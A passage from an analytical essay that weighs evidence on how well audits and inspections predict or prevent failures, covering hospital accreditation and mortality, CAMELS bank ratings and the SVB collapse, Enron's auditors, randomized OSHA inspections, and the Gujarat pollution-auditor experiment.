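Researchers can relate audits to deaths directly in hospitals, because deaths there are common. About one in ten Americans aged 65 or over who enter a hospital with a common medical condition die within 30 days. Detecting a twofold difference in disaster risk took about 91,000 site-years in the earlier example. With the same significance and power, detecting a twofold difference in death rates, such as 5% against 10%, would take fewer than 900 patients. Detecting a difference between 10.2% and 10.6% would take about 180,000. Real studies need more, because patients at the same hospital tend to have similar risks, but Medicare, the US government's health insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over, has records on millions of patients.

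Hospital deaths are still an imperfect proxy for industrial disasters. Most of these patients die individually, from the illness that brought them in. Their deaths reflect the quality of a hospital's everyday care but provide little evidence about its risk of a rare catastrophe.

### How surveyors examine a hospital

In healthcare, "accreditation" means that an outside body has certified the hospital, not that someone has checked the certifier. A US hospital that wants Medicare payments must either get accredited by an approved private organization or have a state agency review it. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) reports that about 75% pay for accreditation. The Joint Commission, a nonprofit, has more than 80% of the market. In 2015 it charged about $18,000 per inspection plus an annual fee (Advisory Board, 2018).

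Accreditors call their visits surveys. The Joint Commission's surveyors arrive unannounced every 18 to 36 months and watch how staff wash their hands, manage medicines and keep notes. They also use "tracers", in which a surveyor picks a patient, follows them through the hospital and checks whether staff meet the standards. *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) describes visits to Danish hospitals by a doctor and a nurse. The pair spent two days on tracers, rated each department they chose on 113 indicators and reported to the hospital's managers on the third day.

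State agencies also inspect on site and without notice, usually to check that a hospital has the staff and policies it needs. Private surveyors look at a broad range of operations, but they too pay less attention to patient outcomes.

### Accredited and state-surveyed hospitals

Lam and colleagues compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies reviewed. They used Medicare records of 4.2 million admissions in 2014 for 15 medical conditions and six kinds of surgery, along with a national survey of patients' experience.

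| Outcome | Accredited | State-surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

The figures for deaths and readmissions adjust for patients' age, sex, poverty and other illnesses, and for each hospital's size, teaching status, ownership and location.

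Lam and colleagues conclude that accreditation "is not associated with lower mortality", which is too strong. Their best estimate is four fewer medical deaths per 1,000 patients at accredited hospitals, with a 95% confidence interval of one to eight fewer. The p-value was 0.03, which missed their significance threshold because they had divided the usual 5% by four to account for their four main comparisons. That is a reasonable precaution against false alarms, but it does not change the estimate.

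It is unclear whether accreditation itself caused the difference. Lam and colleagues expected richer hospitals to seek accreditation, which would make it look more effective than it is. The surgeon Carlos Pellegrini thinks the bias makes accreditation look less effective. He argues in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus* (2019) that large hospitals treat the sickest patients and that billing records don't show how sick they are. The two groups of hospitals did differ: 93% of the state-surveyed hospitals had fewer than 100 beds, and none was a major teaching hospital. Statistical adjustment may not correct well for differences that large.

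The Joint Commission said that "multiple methodological flaws" made the results invalid, according to Dark Daily. But it also calculated from those results that 12,000 fewer patients with the medical conditions died at its hospitals, and Pellegrini repeats the figure. These claims conflict, because if the hospitals are too different to compare, the comparison doesn't show that accreditation saved 12,000 lives.

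The study also cannot show how patients would fare without any inspection, because it compares privately audited hospitals with hospitals reviewed by the government.

The choice of private accreditor seems to matter little. Lam and colleagues found no significant difference in deaths or readmissions between hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission and those with other accreditors. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (Kayfes, 2026) compared 946 large hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission with 97 accredited by DNV, which visits every year and requires ISO 9001 certification. The two groups differed significantly on only one of 24 measures, deaths from heart failure, and chance alone would produce about one such difference. The study did not adjust for other differences between the hospitals.

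### Compliance and deaths in Denmark

Denmark's accreditation program allows a better test of whether audit results identify safer hospitals. The program was mandatory, so hospitals could not choose whether to take part, and researchers could compare hospitals that met more of the standards with those that met fewer.

*Consecutive cycles of hospital accreditation* (Falstie-Jensen, Bogh and Johnsen, 2018) compared death rates among about 278,000 patients at hospitals with different levels of compliance with accreditation standards. At hospitals with high compliance in two successive rounds of surveys, 3.95% of patients died within 30 days, compared with 4.39% at hospitals with low compliance. After adjustment for six patient characteristics, the odds of death were 26% higher at the low-compliance hospitals (confidence interval 11% to 43%). Without the adjustment, they were only about 12% higher,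 so more than half of the estimated difference depends on the adjustment. Readmissions did not differ.

An earlier study of 276,000 patients had a similar result. Mortality was 17% lower at fully accredited hospitals than at partially accredited ones, according to Aarhus University's *Lower mortality in hospitals with high level of accreditation compliance*.

These are among the most favorable results for any audit of how an organization manages risk, because they link the degree of compliance to deaths. But Denmark has only about 30 public hospitals, so a few unusually good or bad ones could strongly affect the result. Falstie-Jensen's *Hospital accreditation* also acknowledges that the lead researcher had worked for the Danish accreditor, which co-financed the thesis that included the earlier study. Good management could also explain both the compliance and the lower mortality.

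Denmark ended mandatory hospital accreditation in 2015, according to *Accreditation as a management tool* by Ellis, Nicolaisen and colleagues. Doctors had complained that preparing for surveys took time away from patients and that the program created too much paperwork.

### Better compliance, uncertain benefits for patients

Hussein, Pavlova and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, reviewed 76 studies from 22 countries. One of the reviewers listed an affiliation with Saudi Arabia's accreditor. After setting aside the weakest studies, they sorted the rest by result:

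| What the studies measured | Favorable | Unfavorable | No clear effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance measures, such as hand hygiene | 18 | 0 | 8 |
| Clinical outcomes, such as deaths and length of stay | 15 | 0 | 5 |
| Patients' satisfaction and experience | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Effects on staff, such as stress | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The clinical outcomes look better in the table than they are, because half of those studies measured length of stay, which was consistently shorter with accreditation. About half of the studies that examined deaths found a benefit, and all of the favorable ones concerned either the Joint Commission or the Danish program. Accreditation therefore appears to improve compliance more reliably than survival.

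A hospital's compliance may also slip once the surveyors leave. *Impact of joint commission international accreditation on occupational health and patient safety*, a 2025 review, describes a study that tracked 23 measures of quality and compliance. Compliance fell immediately after the survey but did not keep falling.

Pellegrini cites a more favorable tally by the Joint Commission, in which 135 of 170 articles supported accreditation or certification. Such a tally counts weak and strong studies equally, and treats a better hand-washing score the same as a lower death rate. It also depends on what counts as support. The Joint Commission's summary of one study says that hospitals complied more as an inspection approached and that the benefit began to diminish afterwards, yet it lists the impact as "Positive".

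More recent studies of patients have found different results. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* (2024) compared trends at accredited and other hospitals and found no significant gains in effectiveness, efficiency or safety. Deaths in accredited hospitals may even have risen. The researchers wondered whether these hospitals had begun to receive sicker patients, but deaths from heart attacks rose too, and the researchers could not explain the increase.

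Results from South Korea are more encouraging. *Comparison of Major Clinical Outcomes between Accredited and Nonaccredited Hospitals* (2021) found somewhat fewer deaths from heart attacks at accredited hospitals. *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* (2020) found that deaths from heart attacks and strokes fell after hospitals were accredited, but general progress in treating these conditions could also explain the decline.

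Only one of the 76 studies that Hussein and colleagues reviewed was a randomized trial. It covered 20 public hospitals in South Africa and found little or no association between accreditation and quality indicators. Lewis and Hinchcliff (2023), in *Hospital accreditation*, examined 33 reviews and found that 14 included this trial, so counting reviews overstates the amount of evidence. They conclude that the impact of accreditation "remains poorly understood".

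### Deaths while surveyors are in the building

*Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted during the week of a Joint Commission survey with patients admitted to the same hospital in the three weeks before and the three weeks after. The survey dates weren't formally randomized, unlike those in the workplace inspection experiments described later. But neither hospitals nor patients know in advance when surveyors will come, so the patients should be similar in all seven weeks.

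The study covered 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012 and about 1.7 million admissions. Healthcare Dive reports that 7.03% of patients admitted in survey weeks died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in the other weeks. That is 2.5% lower in relative terms. Miller, in *Under Scrutiny*, gives 1.5%, presumably after adjusting for remaining differences between the patients. Mortality returned to its earlier level after the surveyors left.

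A fall of 1.5% means about 260 fewer deaths among roughly 240,000 survey-week admissions. The fall is only about twice the standard error for groups of this size, so it barely meets the usual standard for statistical significance. AcademyHealth describes another check, in which the researchers randomly reassigned the survey dates many times and found that chance rarely produced so large a fall.

The fall in deaths was largest at major teaching hospitals, at nearly 6%. Barnett and colleagues suggest that these hospitals have more staff and traditionally prepare more intensively for surveys. Healthcare Dive reports an estimate that year-round vigilance at large teaching hospitals could prevent 3,600 deaths. This estimate is probably too high, because it uses the group with the largest fall and assumes that staff could stay as alert all year as they are during surveys.

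HealthExec's *Mortality improves during surprise Joint Commission inspections* reports that the number of admissions, the kinds of patients and the procedures they had were nearly identical in weeks with and without inspections. This makes it less likely that deaths fell because hospitals postponed risky operations or admitted healthier patients while surveyors were present. The patients could still have differed in how sick they were in ways the records don't show.

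Staff may also have been more careful to follow the rules that surveyors check. The researchers found no change in hospital-acquired infections, preventable pressure ulcers or nonfatal cardiac arrests, although complications after surgery fell slightly. The lack of change is only weak evidence against this explanation, because a 1.5% change in something rarer than death would be very hard to detect.

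Barnett and colleagues favor a more general explanation, that doctors and nurses concentrate harder when someone is watching. Barnett compares them to drivers who slow down when they see a police car. Senior doctors might also cancel leave or spend more time on the wards that week, which would help patients even if no one followed a checklist more closely.

The true effect of being watched may be larger than 1.5%. Many patients admitted the week before a survey were still in the hospital when the surveyors arrived, and patients admitted on the last day of a survey received most of their care after the surveyors had left. Both would narrow the measured difference between the weeks.

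The fall in deaths could be due to staff being watched, but not to accreditation status, which is normally the same the week before a survey as during it. Surveyors are present for only about one week in every 78 to 156, so if observation reduces deaths by 1.5% in that week alone, it prevents only one or two of every 10,000 deaths. To save many lives, accreditation would have to change what staff do in all the other weeks. Barnett and colleagues' method cannot measure such a lasting improvement, because the improvement would also lower deaths in the comparison weeks.

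Their result also suggests that surveyors see a hospital at its best, even when they arrive without warning. In the Danish trial, Ehlers and colleagues tested whether surveyors find more problems on surprise visits. They gave 23 hospitals a survey date, then sent surveyors to a randomly chosen 12 about three months early. On the main four-point scale, the surveyors gave the top rating to 95.9% of items at those 12 hospitals and 96.4% at the others, and the overall difference was not statistically significant.

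The trial's results did not affect accreditation, so hospitals expecting a visit may not have prepared. The ratings also clustered heavily at the top of the scale, which makes differences hard to detect. Even a surprise visit won't show what happens in an ordinary week if staff change their behavior as soon as surveyors walk in. Surveyors would learn more about ordinary practice from records made before they arrived.

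## Bank ratings and company audits before failures

A bank failure is more like a plant disaster than most hospital deaths are, because it involves the whole organization rather than a single patient. Researchers can measure how well bank ratings predicted failure because US examiners have rated banks on a common scale since 1979, and more than 500 US banks failed in the years after the 2008 financial crisis.

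### How examiners rate a bank

The US rating system is called CAMELS, after its six components: capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Capital is the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Liquidity is the bank's ability to pay depositors who want their money back. Sensitivity to market risk includes the losses a bank would have if interest rates rose.

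Examiners rate each component from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), then give the bank a composite rating on the same scale. The definitions of the composite ratings are close to predictions. Failure "appears unlikely" at a bank rated 3, is "a distinct possibility" at one rated 4, and is "highly probable" at one rated 5.

The Management rating is the component most like a process audit because it covers how well directors and managers identify, measure and control the bank's risks. Most of the other components are closer to a physical inspection, such as measuring a pipe's thickness, because they assess the bank's financial condition.

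Bank examiners usually visit every 12 or 18 months and see records that outsiders cannot. Only a bank's senior managers and its supervisors know the resulting ratings directly, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Using CAMELS Ratings to Monitor Bank Conditions*.

### Ratings in the years before failure

Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, used the confidential ratings of about 10,000 commercial banks from 2000 to 2023, of which around 550 failed. The table shows how examiners rated them:

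| Composite rating | All banks | Banks within five years of failure | Banks within one year of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 6% | 1% |
| 2 | 57% | 46% | 6% |
| 3 | 7% | 12% | 6% |
| 4 | 2% | 13% | 17% |
| 5 | 1% | 24% | 70% |

Only 7% of the ratings were satisfactory (1 or 2) in the last year before failure, compared with 52% over the last five years. The five-year figure includes that final year, so if each year contributed equally, about 63% of the ratings from the other four years were satisfactory.

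Most banks with bad ratings did not fail in the next few years. About 30% of banks rated 5 failed within roughly three years, compared with about 6% of banks rated 4 and close to 0% of banks rated 1 or 2.

Correia and colleagues calculate that a model based on the ratings can catch about 75% of failures a year ahead while wrongly flagging less than 1% of the other banks. Catching close to 90% means wrongly flagging around 5%, which is still better than the hypothetical good audit described earlier, which caught 80% of disasters but failed 10% of the other sites.

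Even so, most flagged banks survive the year, because only about 0.29% of banks fail each year. Among 10,000 banks, 29 would fail, and the stricter cutoff would catch about 22 of them and wrongly flag up to 100 others. That list would be very useful to a supervisor deciding where to send more examiners.

### Ratings against public accounts

Anyone can build a rival forecast from the accounts that banks publish every quarter. Correia and colleagues built one from banks' income, their reliance on expensive deposits and their loan growth. They compared forecasts using a measure called AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen failing bank as riskier than a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. These results are for years that the models had not yet seen:

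| When the bank failed | Ratings | Public accounts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one year | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Two to three years later | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Four to five years later | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Examiners' ratings predict failures slightly better than accounts do a year ahead, but clearly worse after that. The one-year row also understates what examiners add. Suppose a model flags just enough banks to catch a tenth of the coming year's failures. About 28% of the flagged banks fail within the year if the model uses only ratings, about 30% if it uses only accounts, and 50% if it uses both, so the examiners must know something that the accounts don't show.

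Examiners' main weakness was in judging the risk of fast growth. Banks whose loans had grown fastest over the previous three years were the most likely to fail in the next five years, but their ratings were only slightly worse than other banks'. From 2000 to 2007, as credit grew unusually fast, the share of banks rated 3 or worse stayed historically low. Correia and colleagues suggest that supervisors may have overlooked the danger, as investors did. Supervisors may also have found it hard to restrain a bank that was still profitable.

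The public accounts depend partly on examiners, because banks often correct their accounts after an examination. Among banks within a year of failure, about 30% revised their capital downward after an exam and only 2% revised it upward. Without examinations, the accounts and any forecasts based on them would probably become less reliable.

### How fast a rating goes stale

A rating describes the bank's condition on the day of the visit. In *A CAMEL rating's shelf life*, written before the system gained its sixth component, Cole and Gunther found that once a rating was more than two quarters old, a model built on public accounts was usually a better predictor of whether the bank would survive.

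Supervisors partly solve this problem by examining weak banks more often. In Correia and colleagues' data, the average gap between exams was 415 days for all banks but 177 days for banks in their last year before failure. This may be one reason the ratings predicted failure so well a year ahead.

The ratings did badly at longer range, apparently because even a fresh rating judges the bank's present condition, and a bank can be in good condition while it makes the loans that will later cause it to fail. Out-of-date ratings don't seem to be the explanation. When Correia and colleagues limited the comparison to the dates of examinations, the ratings compared with the accounts in much the same way.

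Some bank ratings will now go longer between updates. Sanneh (2026), in *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle*, reports that up to 188 more community banks may qualify for the longer interval between exams. Quarterly accounts can cover much of the gap between exams, as long as someone acts on them.

### When the raters also close the bank

A bank usually fails because supervisors decide to close it, so in the one-year result a rating of 5 partly predicts what the examiners' fellow regulators will do. Plant audits do not have this complication, because auditors do not decide whether an accident happens.

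Correia and colleagues used a natural experiment to measure how stricter supervision affects bank failures. Federal examiners are stricter than state examiners, and some banks alternated between the two, so whether a bank's turn for a federal exam came early in the 2008 crisis was close to random. The banks that got stricter supervision were 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail, a large effect given that the average chance of failure was 3.4%.

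Many of these banks were probably beyond saving, so this does not necessarily mean that stricter examinations made banks less safe, as the usual standard would imply. Stricter supervision made banks admit more losses and pay smaller dividends, and supervisors closed the failing ones about a year sooner. The cost to the deposit insurance fund was lower by about 9% of a failed bank's assets, compared with an average cost of 23%. But stricter supervision also reduced lending.

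The experiment covered only smaller state-chartered banks. For those banks, the benefit of a good examination seems to have been that failures cost less.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) tripled its assets from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion at the end of 2021. Its customers were mostly technology companies and their investors, and about 94% of its deposits were above the deposit insurance limit. It put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022.

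Examiners had rated the bank satisfactory throughout its growth. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, described to the Senate in March 2023 how their view changed:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | Examiners issue six findings on liquidity, including weak stress tests and emergency funding plans |
| May 2022 | They issue three findings on the board, risk management and internal audit |
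| August 2022 | They downgrade Management to 3 and rate the parent company's governance and controls "Deficient-1" |
| November 2022 | They issue a finding on how the bank manages interest-rate risk |
| March 8, 2023 | SVB announces a $1.8 billion loss on bonds and a plan to raise capital |
| March 9 | Customers withdraw over $40 billion |
| March 10 | Regulators close the bank, with about $100 billion more in withdrawals expected that day |

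Silicon Valley Bank still had a composite rating of 2 when it failed, along with 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had planned to downgrade its rating for market risk, but the bank failed first. The failure cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion, according to beSpacific's summary of the inspector general's review.

Of the four ways a disaster can follow an audit, SVB's failure best fits the one where examiners found a fault but nobody fixed it in time. In its April review, the Federal Reserve (2023) concluded that supervisors did not fully appreciate the bank's weaknesses as it grew and did not do enough about the ones they identified.

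The SVB case was also partly a wrongful approval. Examiners wrote six findings about the bank's liquidity but kept rating it satisfactory. They had evidence of the problem, since SVB's published accounts showed the losses on its bonds.

SVB had far more open findings than similar banks, so the findings were a real warning. But nobody could have used them to predict when the bank would fail. A bank with the same findings but depositors who were slower to withdraw their money might have had years to fix its problems.

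SVB was also unusual because it failed after sudden withdrawals, which Correia and colleagues found very rarely come before a closure. The typical failing bank loses money on loans for years, and its ratio of capital to assets falls by about 7 percentage points over its last five years. Examiners are good at recognizing this kind of failure, which accounts for much of their excellent record.

### Less weight on management

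US regulators have since made it harder for poor risk management alone to produce a bad rating. The Federal Reserve rates large banking companies separately from CAMELS, on capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. A company used to lose its "well managed" status, and with it some freedom to expand, if it was rated Deficient-1 on any of the three. That grade means deficiencies put the company's prospects of remaining safe and sound at significant risk.

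Since January 2026, a company with one Deficient-1 rating can still count as well managed (Federal Register, 2025). The Fed's board passed the change six to one, with Barr dissenting (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Federal Reserve Revisions to Large Financial Institution Rating*, 2025). By June, about 80% of the largest banks were rated well managed, a sharp increase from 2024 (Campbell, *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system*, 2026). Some of those banks may have improved, but any comparison of the two years has to account for the lower standard.

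SVB's parent had one Deficient-1 rating, for governance and controls. Under the new rule, it would not have lost the status for that rating alone. It still would have lost it because the bank's own Management rating was 3, and the law also requires satisfactory management at the bank.

The council that coordinates US bank supervisors has proposed changing CAMELS in the same direction (Federal Register, 2026). Management would no longer receive "special consideration" in the composite rating. Examiners would generally rate Management 3 or worse for weak risk management only if it resulted in material financial risk. They would also stop treating how well managers respond to recommendations from auditors and supervisors as a separate factor.

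The council's analysis of ratings from 2000 to 2025 suggested that Management had the most influence on composite ratings, particularly in recent years. The council argued that too much attention to paperwork could distract examiners from real financial dangers. It acknowledged that the new ratings might contain less information, but considered this unlikely.

Rossi (2026) argues in *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs* that the changes would keep regulators from seeing clear signs of future problems. Older research offers some support. *The Contribution of On‐Site Examination Ratings to an Empirical Model* found that both the composite rating and the ratings of specific components helped to explain which banks failed. At SVB, supervisors downgraded the management rating but left the liquidity rating at satisfactory, and the bank failed because of its liquidity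 problems.

In failing banks, the ratings for capital, asset quality and earnings worsen most often, but they mostly record losses that have already happened. Regulators reasonably argue that rating management might give an earlier warning. Supervisors could test this with data they already have by checking whether adding the Management rating to the financial ratings improves forecasts of failure two to five years ahead.

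The council (FFIEC, 2026) announced the final revisions on December 4 and recommended that its member agencies adopt them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, will use the old system until it adopts its own changes, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026). The OCC has already told its examiners to focus on material financial risks instead of process and documentation, as Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports.

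### What a clean audit opinion claims

Accountants who audit a company's financial statements have a narrower job than bank examiners. An auditor who gives a clean opinion concludes that the statements present the company's position fairly, in all material respects, under the accounting rules. The auditor provides "reasonable assurance", not a guarantee, that the statements contain no large errors or fraud.

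The accounting firm KPMG gave SVB a clean opinion on February 24, 2023, two weeks before the bank failed. SVB's accounts showed about $16 billion of equity, and a note disclosed about $15 billion of unrealized losses on bonds that the bank intended to hold to maturity. Subtracting those losses would have left almost no equity, but accounting rules did not require the bank to subtract them. KPMG may therefore have been right about the accounts.

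US auditors must make one judgment about the future, which is whether the company can stay in business for a year after the date of the accounts. If they have substantial doubt, they must add a going-concern warning to their opinion. KPMG gave no such warning about SVB.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, gave the energy company Enron clean audit opinions for every year from 1997 to 2000, even though Enron's accounts were wrong. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, about nine months after the last opinion.

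Enron had moved debts and losses into separate partnerships. Accounting rules let it leave a partnership out of its own accounts if, among other conditions, outside investors had put up at least 3% of the partnership's capital and that money was at risk. In a partnership called Chewco, about half of the 3% was not at risk, because Enron had secretly provided collateral for it. In November 2001, Enron corrected four years of its accounts, which removed nearly $600 million of profit, and told investors not to rely on the original versions.

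Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, told Congress that Enron had withheld Chewco's collateral arrangement from the auditors. If so, Chewco was a case of concealment. But he admitted that the auditors had the facts about another partnership and judged them wrongly, so that case was a wrongful approval.

Other evidence suggests that Andersen knew enough to worry. In February 2001, its partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. They discussed the partnerships and the company's aggressive accounting, and decided to stay. An investigation by Enron's board later found that Andersen had billed $5.7 million for advice on Chewco and a related group of partnerships, on top of its normal audit fees. The auditors were therefore judging transactions that their own firm had advised on. They were also paid by the company they audited, a problem that the next section examines.

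Andersen's staff also destroyed Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002, and the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions. By then Andersen had lost nearly all its business.

### How often auditors warn of bankruptcy

A 2013 research review by Elizabeth Carson and colleagues found that about 40% to 50% of US companies that went bankrupt had not received a going-concern warning in their last audit. It also found that 80% to 90% of companies that received such a warning survived the following year.

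Auditors' warnings are informative even though auditors miss many bankruptcies and most of the companies they warn about don't go bankrupt. Suppose 100 of 10,000 companies go bankrupt in a year, and auditors had warned about 55 of them. If 10% to 20% of warned companies go bankrupt, the auditors issued between 275 and 550 warnings. Fewer than 0.5% of the companies without a warning go bankrupt, so a warned company is roughly 20 to 40 times as likely to do so.

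A going-concern warning may prevent the failure it predicts, for example by prompting the owner to put in more money, just as a plant audit may prevent an accident by prompting repairs. The warning may also cause the failure, for example if it leads a bank to refuse to renew a loan. The two error rates don't show how often either happens.

Only 7% of examiners' ratings in a bank's final year were satisfactory, which appears to be a much better record than the accountants'. The comparison is unfair to the accountants because they normally give one yes-or-no judgment a year, while examiners have five grades, can return when a bank gets into trouble, and work for agencies that help decide when it closes.

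### Runs, fraud and frequent failures

A bank can fail because people think it will. If enough depositors withdraw their money at once, the bank has to sell assets at a loss, which gives the remaining depositors a good reason to withdraw theirs too. Publishing a bad rating could start such a run, which is an argument for keeping ratings secret. The argument is much weaker for plants, because publishing an audit report doesn't make a plant's pipes corrode faster.

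Fraud is also a bigger problem in financial audits than in plant audits, because nearly everything a financial auditor examines is a record, often written by the people under suspicion. Those people may also know which records the auditor will ask for. Plant managers can falsify records too, but an auditor who doubts the thickness readings for a pipe can measure it.

Banks are easier to study than plants mainly because their failures are frequent and well recorded. No refinery regulator has comparable data on explosions. Correia and colleagues' data include about 550 bank failures, roughly eight times the 68 disasters that the earlier calculation required. Regulators also collect the same accounts from every bank each quarter, including those that survive. After a costly failure, the law requires an inspector general to review how the agency supervised the bank, as the Federal Reserve OIG's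 *Summary Analysis of Failed Bank Reviews* (2011) explains.

Most of the 550 failures followed the same collapse in property prices, so they are not 550 independent tests. Examiners have shown they can recognize a bank that is slowly failing because of bad loans. They have had far fewer chances to show whether they can spot trouble at a bank like SVB, a task closer to what people want from an audit of a plant that has never had a major accident.

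## Experiments with inspections and auditors' pay

Random assignment avoids the selection effects that could explain many of the results so far. Suppose a regulator oversees 1,000 bleach plants and picks 500 by lottery for inspection. Some plants have careless managers, old pipes or a new owner planning repairs, but none of this affects the draw, so both groups should contain about the same mix. If the inspected plants later have fewer injuries, and the gap is too large to be due to chance, the inspections caused it.

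Inspections that aren't randomly assigned can also look harmful. Inspectors often choose workplaces where they expect trouble, and the Daily Herald notes that a simple study of such workplaces could make it seem that inspections increased injuries.

### Random inspections in California

California's workplace safety agency randomly selects some of the workplaces it inspects. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen, using workers' compensation claims from four years before the inspection to four years after.

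Injury rates fell 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell 26%. The published confidence intervals appear to be on a logarithmic scale. Converted to percentages, they run from about 2% to 16% for injuries and from 8% to 40% for costs. The researchers found no evidence that inspections reduced employment, sales, credit ratings or a firm's chance of survival.

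The comparison in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* was not fully random. According to the US Department of Labor's review, the researchers did not have the list from which the state drew firms, so they had to find comparison firms by matching on industry, region and other features. Some of those firms may have been drawn but not inspected, because inspectors had some discretion. The department therefore classes the study as nonexperimental and rates its causal evidence "moderate".

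Still, the two groups had similar injury rates and trends before the inspections, and firms did not choose whether to be inspected. That makes the study more convincing than a comparison of companies that volunteered for a certificate.

### A larger lottery

The same researchers later studied OSHA's Site-Specific Targeting program, which sends inspectors to workplaces with two to four times the average US injury rate. The program has often used a lottery to decide which ones to visit in a given year, and the researchers could observe both the workplaces it selected and those it didn't. The study covered 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010, mostly factories, warehouses, transportation firms and nursing homes.

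Arnold Ventures, which funded the research, reports the result of the analysis that the researchers had committed to in advance. Being chosen for inspection reduced injuries involving days away from work by 3% over the inspection year and the next three years. Only about 80% of the chosen workplaces were inspected, so the estimated effect of an inspection was 4%, or 0.8 fewer injuries. The p-value was 0.07, just short of the usual standard for significance. As in California, the study found no significant effects on business.

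The published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), reports a larger effect, with each inspection leading to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%. Part of the difference is probably due to the comparison group, since over the next three years OSHA also inspected 24% of the workplaces that lost the lottery. Dividing the 3% by the gap in inspection rates, 80% minus 24%, gives about 5%. The rest may come from the longer follow-up and other changes in method. Even the more cautious 4% figure would be a good return. At $3,400 per inspection, OSHA would have spent about $4,250 for each serious injury avoided, not counting what employers spent on repairs.

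Johnson and colleagues also estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces where a statistical model predicted the largest benefit. Choosing those with the most expected injuries would have prevented nearly as many.

These effects are smaller than the estimated 20% reduction from OHSAS 18001 certification in the United States or the 14% from Alberta's program. Preparing for a certificate takes months, so certification could plausibly have a larger effect than a single inspection. But an inspector can impose penalties and a private auditor can't, so it would be a little surprising if certification worked several times as well. The gap is a reason to suspect that some selection effect remains in the certification studies.

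### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on auditors comes from Gujarat, India, where highly polluting plants must submit an environmental audit every year. Auditors visit three times a year to measure pollution and examine how the plant manages it. Under the usual system, the plant chooses and pays its auditor.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) had reason to doubt these audits. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported. The system had rules against cheating, such as barring a firm from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row and allowing the regulator to strip dishonest auditors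 of their licenses.

The researchers and the regulator randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a different system for two years. It had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
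4. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the usual system, without telling the auditors that they might. The regression estimates imply the following results for all pollutants together:

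| Share of readings | Usual system: auditors | Usual system: repeat readings | New system: auditors | New system: repeat readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |
| Just within it (75% to 100% of the limit) | 37% | 10% | 18% | 9% |

Under the usual system, auditors falsely reported 29% of all readings as within the legal limit. Since 44% of the repeat readings were over the limit, auditors hid roughly two-thirds of the violations. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

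For soot and dust from boilers, auditors reported 73% of plants in a narrow range just under the limit, while the engineers found only 19% there. Plants knew when the auditors were coming, so some may have run their pollution controls harder that day. That could explain some low readings, but not why so many fell just under the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at plants where the central fund paid them. Incentives therefore seem to have mattered more than competence, and the difference between the systems was not simply due to better auditors moving to the new one.

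When the researchers measured pollution again about six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The 0.21 estimate depends on several extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping their readings at the 99th percentile lowers it to 0.11, although the researchers give good reasons to think those readings were real.

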